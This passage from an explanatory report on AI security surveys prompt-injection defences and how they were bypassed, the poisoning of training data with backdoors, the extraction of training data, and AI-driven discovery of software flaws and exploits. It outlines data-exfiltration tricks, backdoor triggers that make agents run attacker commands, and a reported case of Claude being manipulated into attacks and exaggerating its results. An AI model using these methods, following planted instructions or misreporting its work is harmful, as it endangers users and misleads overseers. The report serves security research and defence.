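- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have any two of these during a session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. The name comes from a rule for programmers on Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser. Willison notes that under this rule, in place since 2019, they may combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

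Meta's list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third item is broader. Willison's test covers only data theft, so an agent that reads Anna's email and can delete messages but can't send any would pass. The same agent would fail Meta's test, which also covers changes such as deleting a message.

The rule is less clear about an agent that reads strangers' comments and posts replies from a company's account. The agent has no private data, so it seems to have only two of the properties, yet a planted instruction could make it promote a scam to the company's customers. A cautious engineer would count the account as a sensitive system, which gives the agent all three properties, but a hurried engineer might not.

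The Rule of Two is easier to apply than CaMeL because nobody has to build an interpreter or label any data. It is also cruder, because it requires supervision from the start for an agent with all three properties, whereas CaMeL can let such an agent do most of a job and interrupt only at the suspicious step.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts only the last stage of data theft. It limits the requests that ChatGPT can send to other computers, using fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. Willison approves of it for that reason.

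OpenAI says the mode does not stop planted instructions from reaching ChatGPT. They can still arrive in an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page and change the answer. If Anna uploads a contract with the hidden line "The penalty clause no longer applies", ChatGPT may repeat this in its answer. She may then sign the contract because of that answer, even though no data has left her account.

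The mode also protects only people who turn it on. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said it was "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful, and recommended it to people whose job or data puts them at higher risk. Willison concluded from this that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined thief.

### Holes in fixed rules

A fixed rule enforces what its author wrote, which may differ from what the author meant. By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only internet addresses on an approved list. The list included Anthropic's own service for developers, where any customer can store files. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted instruction could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service, without contacting any address outside the list.

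The letter-by-letter trick that Ayush Paul used on Claude's chatbot in July 2026 had been possible in theory since September 2025, when Anthropic warned in its developer documentation that Claude could open links found on pages it had already fetched and that some risk remained. Willison read the documentation when it came out and tested the chatbot. He concluded that nobody could use the feature to steal data, because Claude couldn't make up an address. He hadn't considered that an attacker could make up all the addresses in advance and let Claude spell out a secret by choosing among them.

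Other companies made similar mistakes. The list of approved sites for Google's coding tool Antigravity included one where anyone can set up a page that records its visitors. The tool also blocked its agent from opening certain files of passwords and keys, but the agent printed one with a general-purpose command instead. Microsoft let Copilot Cowork send email to the user's own inbox without approval, but a message could contain a picture stored on an attacker's server, and opening the message sent data there.

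Unlike the failures of trained models, these holes can be closed completely. Once Anthropic changed the rule, Paul's method stopped working for everyone, whereas retraining a model would only have made the method less likely to succeed. But it is hard to know whether fixed rules have any holes left, and in each of these cases an outsider publicised the hole.

### Why most agents remain unrestricted

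In June 2025, eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and elsewhere published a collection of safer designs for agents. The designs work by preventing agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", as the researchers acknowledged (Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*), but companies sell agents on the promise that they can do such tasks.

The Economist complained in September 2025 that companies were launching tools with the lethal trifecta built in. A year later the main products still left much of the choice of safeguards to the user. OpenAI made Lockdown Mode optional. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which relies largely on a model to judge each command, the default for most Claude Code plans.

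That may be a reasonable trade-off for a company whose customers mostly face crude attacks. The strongest models now resist most standard attacks without added defences, while strict policies can prevent an agent from finishing half the work it would otherwise complete. But Willison wrote in August 2026 that the newest models have proved very good at getting through firewalls when they treat an instruction as trustworthy. He therefore wants to look harder for a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

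## Poisoned training data and data that models give away

An attacker who gets text into a model's training data can change the model itself for everyone who uses it, whereas an instruction planted in an email affects the model only while it is reading that email. Models also memorise some of their training data, and outsiders can sometimes get them to repeat it.

### Buying a place in a dataset

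Researchers had written hundreds of papers on what poisoned training data could do, but few had asked how an attacker would get it into a dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten popular image datasets. These datasets are usually lists of web addresses with a label or caption for each picture, and people who train on them download the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses use expired domain names, and anyone who buys one of those names can choose which pictures later downloaders receive.

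An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60, and between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets for $1,000. Earlier experiments had shown that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset could be enough, although in those experiments the attacker could also rewrite the captions.

Carlini and colleagues described a second way to poison training data, using Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. If an attacker makes a false edit just before Wikipedia makes a copy, the edit stays in that copy even if an editor quickly corrects the live page.

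The first attack has a simple remedy. The dataset's maintainer publishes a digital fingerprint of each picture, and the downloading program rejects any picture that doesn't match, but this also excludes pictures that the owner has merely resized. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers knew of no real attack of either kind.

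### 250 documents

Most earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean writing 260 million tokens of poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a small number of documents was enough, and that this number stayed nearly constant as the training data grew (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

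They planted a backdoor, a hidden response that a model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a few hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into each model's training data.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. One likely reason the attack still worked on them is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution.

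Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without any further training. A model that produces gibberish at a trigger phrase is a nuisance, but it doesn't help anyone steal data. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and the backdoor slowly faded as the model trained on more clean text.

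In a separate experiment, the team did plant more harmful behaviour, training a model to obey dangerous requests when a trigger followed them. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But this time the team put the poison in the fine-tuning data, the smaller collection that developers use in later training. Developers usually choose this data privately, so an outsider would find it harder to tamper with than the public web.

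### A harmful command that survived later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), another team that included Carlini and Javier Rando, planted a harmful action by poisoning only the web text used in the first stage of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained small models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command giving the attacker control of the user's machine.

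The largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the command for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed anything wrong.

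The 92.7% figure counts a request as a success for the attacker if any of 32 tries produced the command, so the average success rate for a single try could be as low as about 8%. And 0.1% of this training data was roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare trigger, the model produced the command for 1.4% of requests. They ran that test only once, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave a lower figure, so the exact figure is unreliable.

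It may therefore be much easier to plant a trigger that makes a model produce gibberish than one that makes an agent take a harmful action. But the two studies used different models, triggers and later training, so we can't tell from them how many poisoned documents an attacker would generally need to cause a harmful action.

Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering the training data will solve the problem, because their most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing. They would rather check an agent's commands before execution. This works whether a bad command came from poisoned training data or a planted email, and Tramèr and Debenedetti took the same approach to prompt injection.

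### Getting past the data filters

Developers discard most of the web before training, so an attacker can't assume that a planted document will reach the model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that comments posted on other people's websites would reach a model. They simulated posting the comments on saved copies of web pages to avoid polluting real sites.

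They found comments on 3.4% of pages. When a program extracted the main text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for spam, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page that a planted comment reaches the training data. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages but would post only about 6,500 times, because most pages have no comments. The estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, so moderators and login requirements would raise the number of pages needed.

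Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but their experiments give a reason for doubt. They trained models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then gave them clean instruction training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the larger ones kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their backdoor grew stronger as models got larger.

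Training on clean data may weaken a general preference because the data covers the same kind of question, but it may leave a backdoor in place because the data rarely includes anything resembling the trigger. Neither team tested this explanation. The largest model in either study had 4 billion weights, far fewer than commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but concede that confirming this would take much more computing power than they had.

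### Whether a record was in the training data

Reza Shokri, then at Cornell Tech, studied a leak that doesn't require the model to repeat its training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*). Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease to work out the right dose of a drug. Anyone who learns that Anna's record was in the training data also learns that she has the disease.

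The attack works because models often respond differently to records they trained on, for instance with more confidence. Shokri's team built imitation models and chose their training data, so they knew which records each one had trained on. They used the imitations to train another program to recognise the difference, then applied that program to the target model.

The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models of shopping habits built with Google's commercial service and 74% against those built with Amazon's. Guessing would be right half the time if members and non-members were equally common. The attack was also more than 70% accurate on hospital records from Texas. These models were classifiers, which sort records into categories, so the figures don't apply to today's language models.

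### Getting memorised text out

Carlini, Tramèr and others recovered whole passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). Sixteen of the passages contained private individuals' contact details. One identifying code that they recovered appeared in only one training document. The model could also reproduce some text that had since disappeared from the web.

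Milad Nasr, then at Google DeepMind and later the first-named author of *The Attacker Moves Second*, worked with Carlini and others to measure how much an attacker could recover. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of memorisation:

- A passage *x* is extractable if an attacker without the training data can write a prompt *p* that makes the model output *x* exactly.
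- It is discoverable if the model outputs *x* when somebody who has the training data supplies the text that came before it.

Earlier studies had found that about 1% of training data was discoverable, but the attack on GPT-2 had verifiably extracted only about 0.00001%. Nasr's team showed that this gap existed mostly because extracted passages were hard to verify. The GPT-2 researchers had searched Google by hand for each suspicious passage. When Nasr's team searched the training data automatically, the same kind of attack yielded hundreds of thousands to millions of different passages from each open model.

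The team extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT for $200, after finding a way to make it abandon its chatbot style. Until then, ChatGPT had seemed to have memorised almost nothing, because training it to behave as an assistant had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it. The team reported the flaw to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

Later products also leaked training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues report tests from August and September 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1 first. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though they mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily.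 The results matter for copyright lawsuits, but they are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could recover a private letter that appeared online once.

### Hidden reasoning in public logs

Models can also reveal data that people give them during use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies hide this text, partly to protect their methods, and send it to the user's computer in encrypted blocks. Developers sometimes publish records of their sessions without knowing what the blocks contain.

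*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to read such blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to the summary that Schneier (2026) reproduces, 315,320 blocks decoded from public collections contained 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. The credentials included 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

That is fewer than two items per thousand blocks, and much of the personal information belonged to people invented for tests of agents. But a single working key can be enough for a break-in. Some secrets leaked because the user had asked the agent to remove sensitive details from a session before publishing it, and the model listed those details in its hidden reasoning to do so. The researchers reported the flaw to the companies and proposed fixes.

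### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. A training procedure *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The probabilities come from randomness in the training, exp(*ε*) is about 2.718 to the power *ε*, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. So the hospital would be almost as likely to get the same model if it had left out Anna's record.

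*ε* determines how close "almost" is. Leaving *δ* aside, at *ε* = 2 including Anna's record can make a result at most 7.4 times as likely. Someone who thought there was an even chance that her record was in the data could become at most 88% sure of it after studying the model. At *ε* = 16 the factor is about 9 million, which guarantees almost nothing, though known attacks may reveal much less than the limit allows.

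The guarantee doesn't cover general facts. If the model learns that a certain gene predicts a disease, it may reveal Anna's risk even if she never gave the hospital her data. Shokri and colleagues argue that no useful model can avoid this.

Nicolas Papernot, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, led the development of PATE, a method described in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). A hospital using PATE divides its patient records among many "teacher" models, which vote on each new case. It adds random noise to the vote counts and uses the winning answers to train a "student", the only model it releases. Each patient's record reaches only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote on each case.

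PATE needs enough data to train many separate teachers, and it probably needs more teachers when there are more possible answers. That is a serious drawback for a language model, which chooses each token from a list of many thousands. Developers of language models have more often used a method that Goodfellow helped introduce in 2016. It limits how much each example can change the weights and adds noise to every update.

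### The price of private training

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion weights that Google trained using that method throughout. Its developers set *ε* to 2, tested about a million samples of training text and detected no memorisation. But the model performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, while a non-private Google model of the same size scored 40%.

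The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If Anna's address appears in five sequences, the guarantee for all five together is only *ε* = 10, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 22,000. Because the guarantee weakens with each added sequence, it would give no meaningful protection against 250 poisoned documents.

Private training may also lead to more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an older model on new Wikipedia articles about AI and had it write articles on the same topics. An automatic checker accepted 37.7% of its claims after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training with *ε* at 8. When the model had failed to learn something, it made things up rather than leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues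 therefore advise caution in medicine and law, where privacy matters most.

A less demanding option is to start with an ordinary model and use private training only for the sensitive data added later. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) question whether the result should be called private, since the original model trained on text scraped from the web without such protection. VaultGemma's developers share this concern, which is one reason they trained their model privately from the start. They expect better methods to narrow the gap in performance.

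Their measurements also give developers a reason to wait, because newer non-private Gemma models memorise less than older ones, although all of them still memorise some training data. That improvement may be enough for a company that wants to keep its model from reciting web pages. But a hospital has to protect each patient, and a low average rate of memorisation doesn't show which patients' records the model could still reveal.

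## AI that finds and exploits software flaws

For years Nicholas Carlini attacked machine-learning models because, he says, they weren't capable enough to help him attack anything else. By early 2026 he was using them to find flaws in web browsers, operating systems and other ordinary programs. Such findings can help programmers fix the flaws or criminals exploit them.

### How a model looks for a flaw

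Programmers wrote much of the world's most important software in C and C++, which leave them to check how much memory each piece of data needs. If a program copies 300 characters into a space meant for 100, the other 200 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which researchers call memory corruption. An attacker who chooses those characters can often crash the program and sometimes take it over.

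Claude found a 22-year-old flaw in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. One computer locks a file and gives itself an extremely long name. When a second computer asks for the same file, the server sends a refusal that includes the lock holder's name, but it hasn't set aside enough memory for such a long name. In *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini said such flaws are easy to understand once somebody explains them. This one was hard to find because triggering it takes two cooperating computers sending messages in the right order.

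Before language models, researchers mostly automated the search for flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers do badly when a program checks its input before processing it. Many network messages, for example, carry a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message, and a random message almost never has the right one. A language model can read the code that does the check, write code to calculate the correct checksum, and continue testing.

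A model can also use a program's history to find flaws. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe how Claude searched Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, first with a fuzzer and then by reading the code, and found nothing significant. It then read the record of past changes and found a security fix. It looked for other places where the program called the same function without the fix, found one, and built a file that crashed the program.

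Carlini estimates that about 90% of vulnerability research consists of matching code against known kinds of flaw, and models have been trained on text about nearly all of them. A model can also test its guesses with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. An input that triggers it is close to proof of a real bug. Most files in a large program contain nothing of interest, so people get bored and soon learn to skip them, but Carlini can have a model check every file.

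### A simple procedure and 500 flaws

In 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan found an unknown flaw in Linux using OpenAI's o3 model without any tools or supporting software, as he explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. Carlini's procedure is only a little more elaborate. A model first scores a program's files from 1 to 5 for how likely they are to contain something interesting, and he drops the lowest-scoring ones. He then runs Claude Code over the program many times, suggesting a different file as the starting point each time so that the runs don't all find the same thing. A second copy of the model then tries to confirm each reported flaw on a clean copy of the program.

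The second pass catches a common mistake. Early in a long session, the model may add a shortcut to the program for testing, such as a way to log in without permission. Hours later, it has lost track of the change and reports the shortcut as a flaw.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Carlini and colleagues announced the same day that they had used Claude to find and validate more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. They concentrated on memory corruption because it is easy to verify. Claude sorted the crashes and removed duplicates, and then Anthropic's researchers checked what was left, with outside researchers joining them later.

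Carlini told the podcast that most of the 500 came from an older project, although people often quote the number together with the simple procedure. In that project, his team gave Claude the same entry points that OSS-Fuzz, a long-running service, uses to test open-source programs with fuzzers. The result is impressive because fuzzers had already searched that code for years. But Carlini said that some crashes found this way can never happen in the real program, and that others come from mistakes in the test code. He did not say whether any of those were among the 500.

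Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided an outside check. According to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number it had repaired in all of 2025. Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 inputs that crashed the browser. All of them turned out to be real bugs, but Mozilla rated only one in eight as serious.

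There is less evidence for flaws that don't crash anything. Carlini had Claude look for flaws in Ghost, a popular website-publishing program that had no critical flaw on record. Claude found an SQL injection that let a visitor without an account take over the administrator's account, and it wrote the exploit. No tool can confirm this kind of flaw automatically, so Carlini checked it by hand, as he does with all such reports before he sends them.

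A single search can also miss a lot. For the OSS-Fuzz project, Carlini's team ran Claude about 20 times from each entry point, and from some entry points only two of the 20 runs found anything. If each run independently has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw, 20 runs will miss it 12% of the time, ten runs 35% and five runs 59%. Carlini ran Claude only five or ten times on each interesting file in Linux. When asked about Ghost, he said he did not feel confident about its security after finishing a round.

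### Carlini changes his mind

Carlini hadn't expected language models to become useful for finding and exploiting software flaws. In talks between about 2018 and 2021, he treated them as "fun toys to play around with", even after the release of GPT-3. He assumed that a program trained to predict the next word could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." He thought that within three to five years models might either outperform experts at most intellectual work or improve only in ordinary ways. He still believed that something fundamental would eventually stop their progress, but admitted he had "no earthly idea" what it would be.

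He had already accepted a job at Anthropic when he published this, a few days before he started work there. He left Google DeepMind partly because he was frustrated by how hard it had become to publish his research there (Willison, 2025).

A year later his tone was more urgent. On a slide from a March 2026 conference talk, which the blogger rob137 reproduces, Carlini wrote that models can find and exploit unknown flaws in critical software and "are getting good scarily fast". On another slide he called Claude a better vulnerability researcher than himself. He explained on the podcast that he meant Claude can cover more code, since he can't read every file in Linux. Given 300 lines of self-contained code and equal time, he said, he would still win because "I'm still more intelligent than the model".

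He also said that more computing power keeps producing better models, which he "didn't want to believe". He had once spent weeks carefully building supports for a weak model, but they hindered its successors. He saw no sign that the improvement would stop in the next six to twelve months.

### Ptacek on the price of attention

Thomas Ptacek, one of the podcast's hosts, works for the cloud-hosting company Fly.io. He learned to write exploits in the 1990s and spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living. Soon after the interview he published *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), in which he predicted that coding agents would transform exploit development "within the next few months".

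He argues that most software has been protected partly by good engineering and partly because very few people can write difficult exploits, and those people choose their targets carefully. He remembers elite researchers learning obscure details of how computers draw fonts because font code helped them break into browsers, and a reliable way into a browser is worth a great deal of money.

Nobody skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws spent months on a hospital's printer or a regional bank's router. A criminal who broke into one could still make money from ransomware, but an expert could make more elsewhere. Companies came to rely on experts ignoring these targets, though they never said so. If an AI agent can do the expert's work for the price of running it, attackers no longer have to choose between targets, and Ptacek expects them to attack everything.

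He worries less about Chrome and the iPhone, which have large security teams and update themselves. Some of the other devices can't be repaired until somebody drives to the building and presses a button. He also thinks keeping source code secret now gives almost no protection, because AI agents can find flaws by studying the finished program. He fears politicians will react to a wave of hospital hacks with badly written restrictions on security research.

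The argument is strongest on incentives, since it explains why a flaw can survive for 20 years in a program that thousands of companies use. But a criminal who obtains an exploit for an obscure router may not find a profitable use for it. Attackers also have to choose victims, move through their networks and get paid, and cheap exploits don't remove all of that work.

### What his colleagues doubted

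Ptacek spent a week discussing his forecast with experienced vulnerability researchers. None disagreed with its direction, but two thought he had overstated it.

A friend at a large software company thought layered defences would keep flaws difficult to exploit even after they became easy to find. A modern browser, for example, runs each web page in a sandbox, a confined area with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker who takes over the page must also break out of the sandbox. Early results were consistent with his view. Opus 4.6 produced a working Firefox exploit in one or two of about 500 attempts, even though Ben Asher and colleagues had removed the sandbox for the test.

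Within weeks Anthropic had evidence on the other side. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that a new model, Mythos, combined four flaws in one browser to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. That disproves the claim that layered defences stop every agent. But they also report failures, including one against the kind of barrier the friend had in mind. Mythos found a flaw in a program that keeps customers' virtual computers apart on shared machines, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

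The same friend believed that people who combined models with specialist code-analysis tools would still get the best results. Julien Lair agrees in *From AI Agents to RCE* (2026). His employer, the French security company Quarkslab, built a system that takes a model through separate stages of exploration, analysis, checking and exploitation. Together, the flaws it found in FreeRDP, a program for controlling computers remotely, let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. A human researcher guided the process and checked the findings.

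Carlini's experience suggests the opposite. He says that on one test of scientific work, a model scored about 40% with the software its designers had built around it, and about 92% when he replaced that software with plain Claude Code. But he accepts that specialist systems can save money, and Anthropic pays for his computing. A small firm with a fixed budget may well need the tools he can do without. To settle the question, somebody would have to run both approaches on the same program with the same budget.

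The person Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows expects agents to produce working exploits for nearly everything, but only as variations on methods that people have written down. Of the doubts about these agents, this one has held up best. Many of the best techniques are undocumented, and nobody knows whether agents can rediscover them. Carlini said in March that he could understand every flaw Claude had reported, and that he had seen nothing like AlphaGo, the Go program whose moves surprised its human opponents. Ptacek replies that most exploits don't need new ideas, and that his own most damaging finds "tended to be the boring ones".

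### From finding a flaw to using it

A flaw does no harm until somebody writes an exploit for it. Anthropic's tests of Mythos in April 2026 showed a much larger change in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a Firefox task that Opus 4.6 had almost always failed. Mythos produced 181 working exploits, compared with two from Opus 4.6. The exploits attacked the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, not a complete browser with its sandbox.

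They also ran each model once from about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz programs and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program.

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | 150–175 at level 1, about 100 at level 2 | 595 |
| Crashes at levels 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Complete control (level 5) | 0 | 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |

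Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to join small footholds into a complete attack concerned them most. This ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave the model to selected partners instead of releasing it generally.

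The cost was low for a company but not trivial for an individual. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Attackers can avoid searching for new flaws by exploiting ones that a software company has already fixed. When the company publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong, then attack people who haven't updated. Researchers call these already-fixed flaws N-days, and flaws that the maintainers don't yet know about zero-days. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days.

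According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, Mythos developed exploits for 18 of the 21 repaired flaws in Microsoft products on which it was tested. The first took 31 minutes, and each cost less than $2,000. A human expert might have needed weeks. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the flaws as unlikely or less likely. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* adds that publicly available models could also build working exploits when their safeguards were off, so keeping Mythos from the public does not remove the danger.

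### How much of this to believe

Nearly all of these figures come from the company that sells the model. Willison (2026) says that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement about it, but he thinks Anthropic's caution was justified in this case.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a long-standing critic of claims about language models, argued in May 2026 that Mythos was close to the existing trend. Whether he is right depends on the measure. Mythos caused two to four times as many crashes as Opus 4.6, which looks like an ordinary step from one model to the next, but it also wrote about 90 times as many Firefox exploits, which seems too large an increase to fit the trend.

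Both could be true of the same model. If an exploit takes ten steps and every step has to work, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will finish about one exploit in 165. If the model improves to 90% per step, it will finish more than one in three. The steps of a real exploit vary in difficulty and depend on one another, but the example shows that gradual progress in skill can suddenly change what an attacker can do. Marcus's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that Mythos was a scientific breakthrough than against the warnings about it.

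In April, the UK AI Security Institute reported the results of an independent test on a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. But the network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test shows that a model can carry out a long attack without help, but not that it would succeed against a company with a competent security team.

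Another objection is to the claim that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws. When Anthropic announced this, software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, and Anthropic wouldn't describe the rest in case criminals used them. Security contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues extend that result to the unreviewed flaws, but they send the most severe reports for review first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest.

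They concede that this makes some claims hard to verify and offer a partial remedy. For several unrepaired flaws, they published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the document that describes the flaw. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Readers can then calculate the code themselves, and a match proves that Anthropic had the same document in April. Readers cannot use this method to check claims about flaws without a fingerprint.

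Open-source maintainers had the best reason to be sceptical, because people kept sending them convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, was among the most prominent to complain, and curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. But by April 2026, Willison quotes him as saying, he was getting less rubbish and many more reports, a lot of them very good, and spending hours a day on them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, noticed the same change.

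Their testimony is stronger evidence than a developer's benchmark, since neither has a model to sell and both would have preferred fewer reports. It answers the objection that models only invent flaws, though they still invent some. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online, and security staff had to check them all.

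### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The attackers got Claude to do this by telling it that it was testing defences for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people needed for only a handful of decisions. Claude also exaggerated its results, and some of the passwords it reported obtaining didn't work.

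Google's threat researchers have since tracked how criminals and spies use these tools. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal had planned to use it against many victims at once, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

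In August, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations by combining two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, four days after the flaws became public. The security company GreyNoise thinks they probably used AI to build the exploits and choose targets, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Print servers are the kind of unglamorous target that Ptacek had said experts used to ignore. ITPro reports that another attacker used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in less than six hours.

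The November edition, published on the 16th under the same title, claims that agentic attacks have crossed "a significant threshold". Google Threat Intelligence Group bases this claim largely on a program called exploit_agent, found on a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. The program, which connects to several language models, monitors popular web applications for fixes, compares the code before and after each one, identifies the flaw, then writes an exploit and launches it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole sequence "without a human in the loop".

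NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google did not name the operator or say how many organisations were affected. The server held data stolen from victims, but Google did not establish that the attacker had got in using an exploit written by the program. The program works on N-days, so up-to-date software would have been safe from it.

In March, Carlini had said he worried about this. Most real break-ins involve software that somebody forgot to update, and a model needs little new skill to find and attack it. He couldn't measure the danger because he had no right to scan other people's computers, a restriction that wouldn't stop criminals.

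The group's statistics are harder to interpret. It counted an average of 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 22 in August 2026. AI may have caused some of the increase, but August could have been an unusual month, since the average for 2026 was 11. The count also doesn't separate exploits written by models from those written by people.

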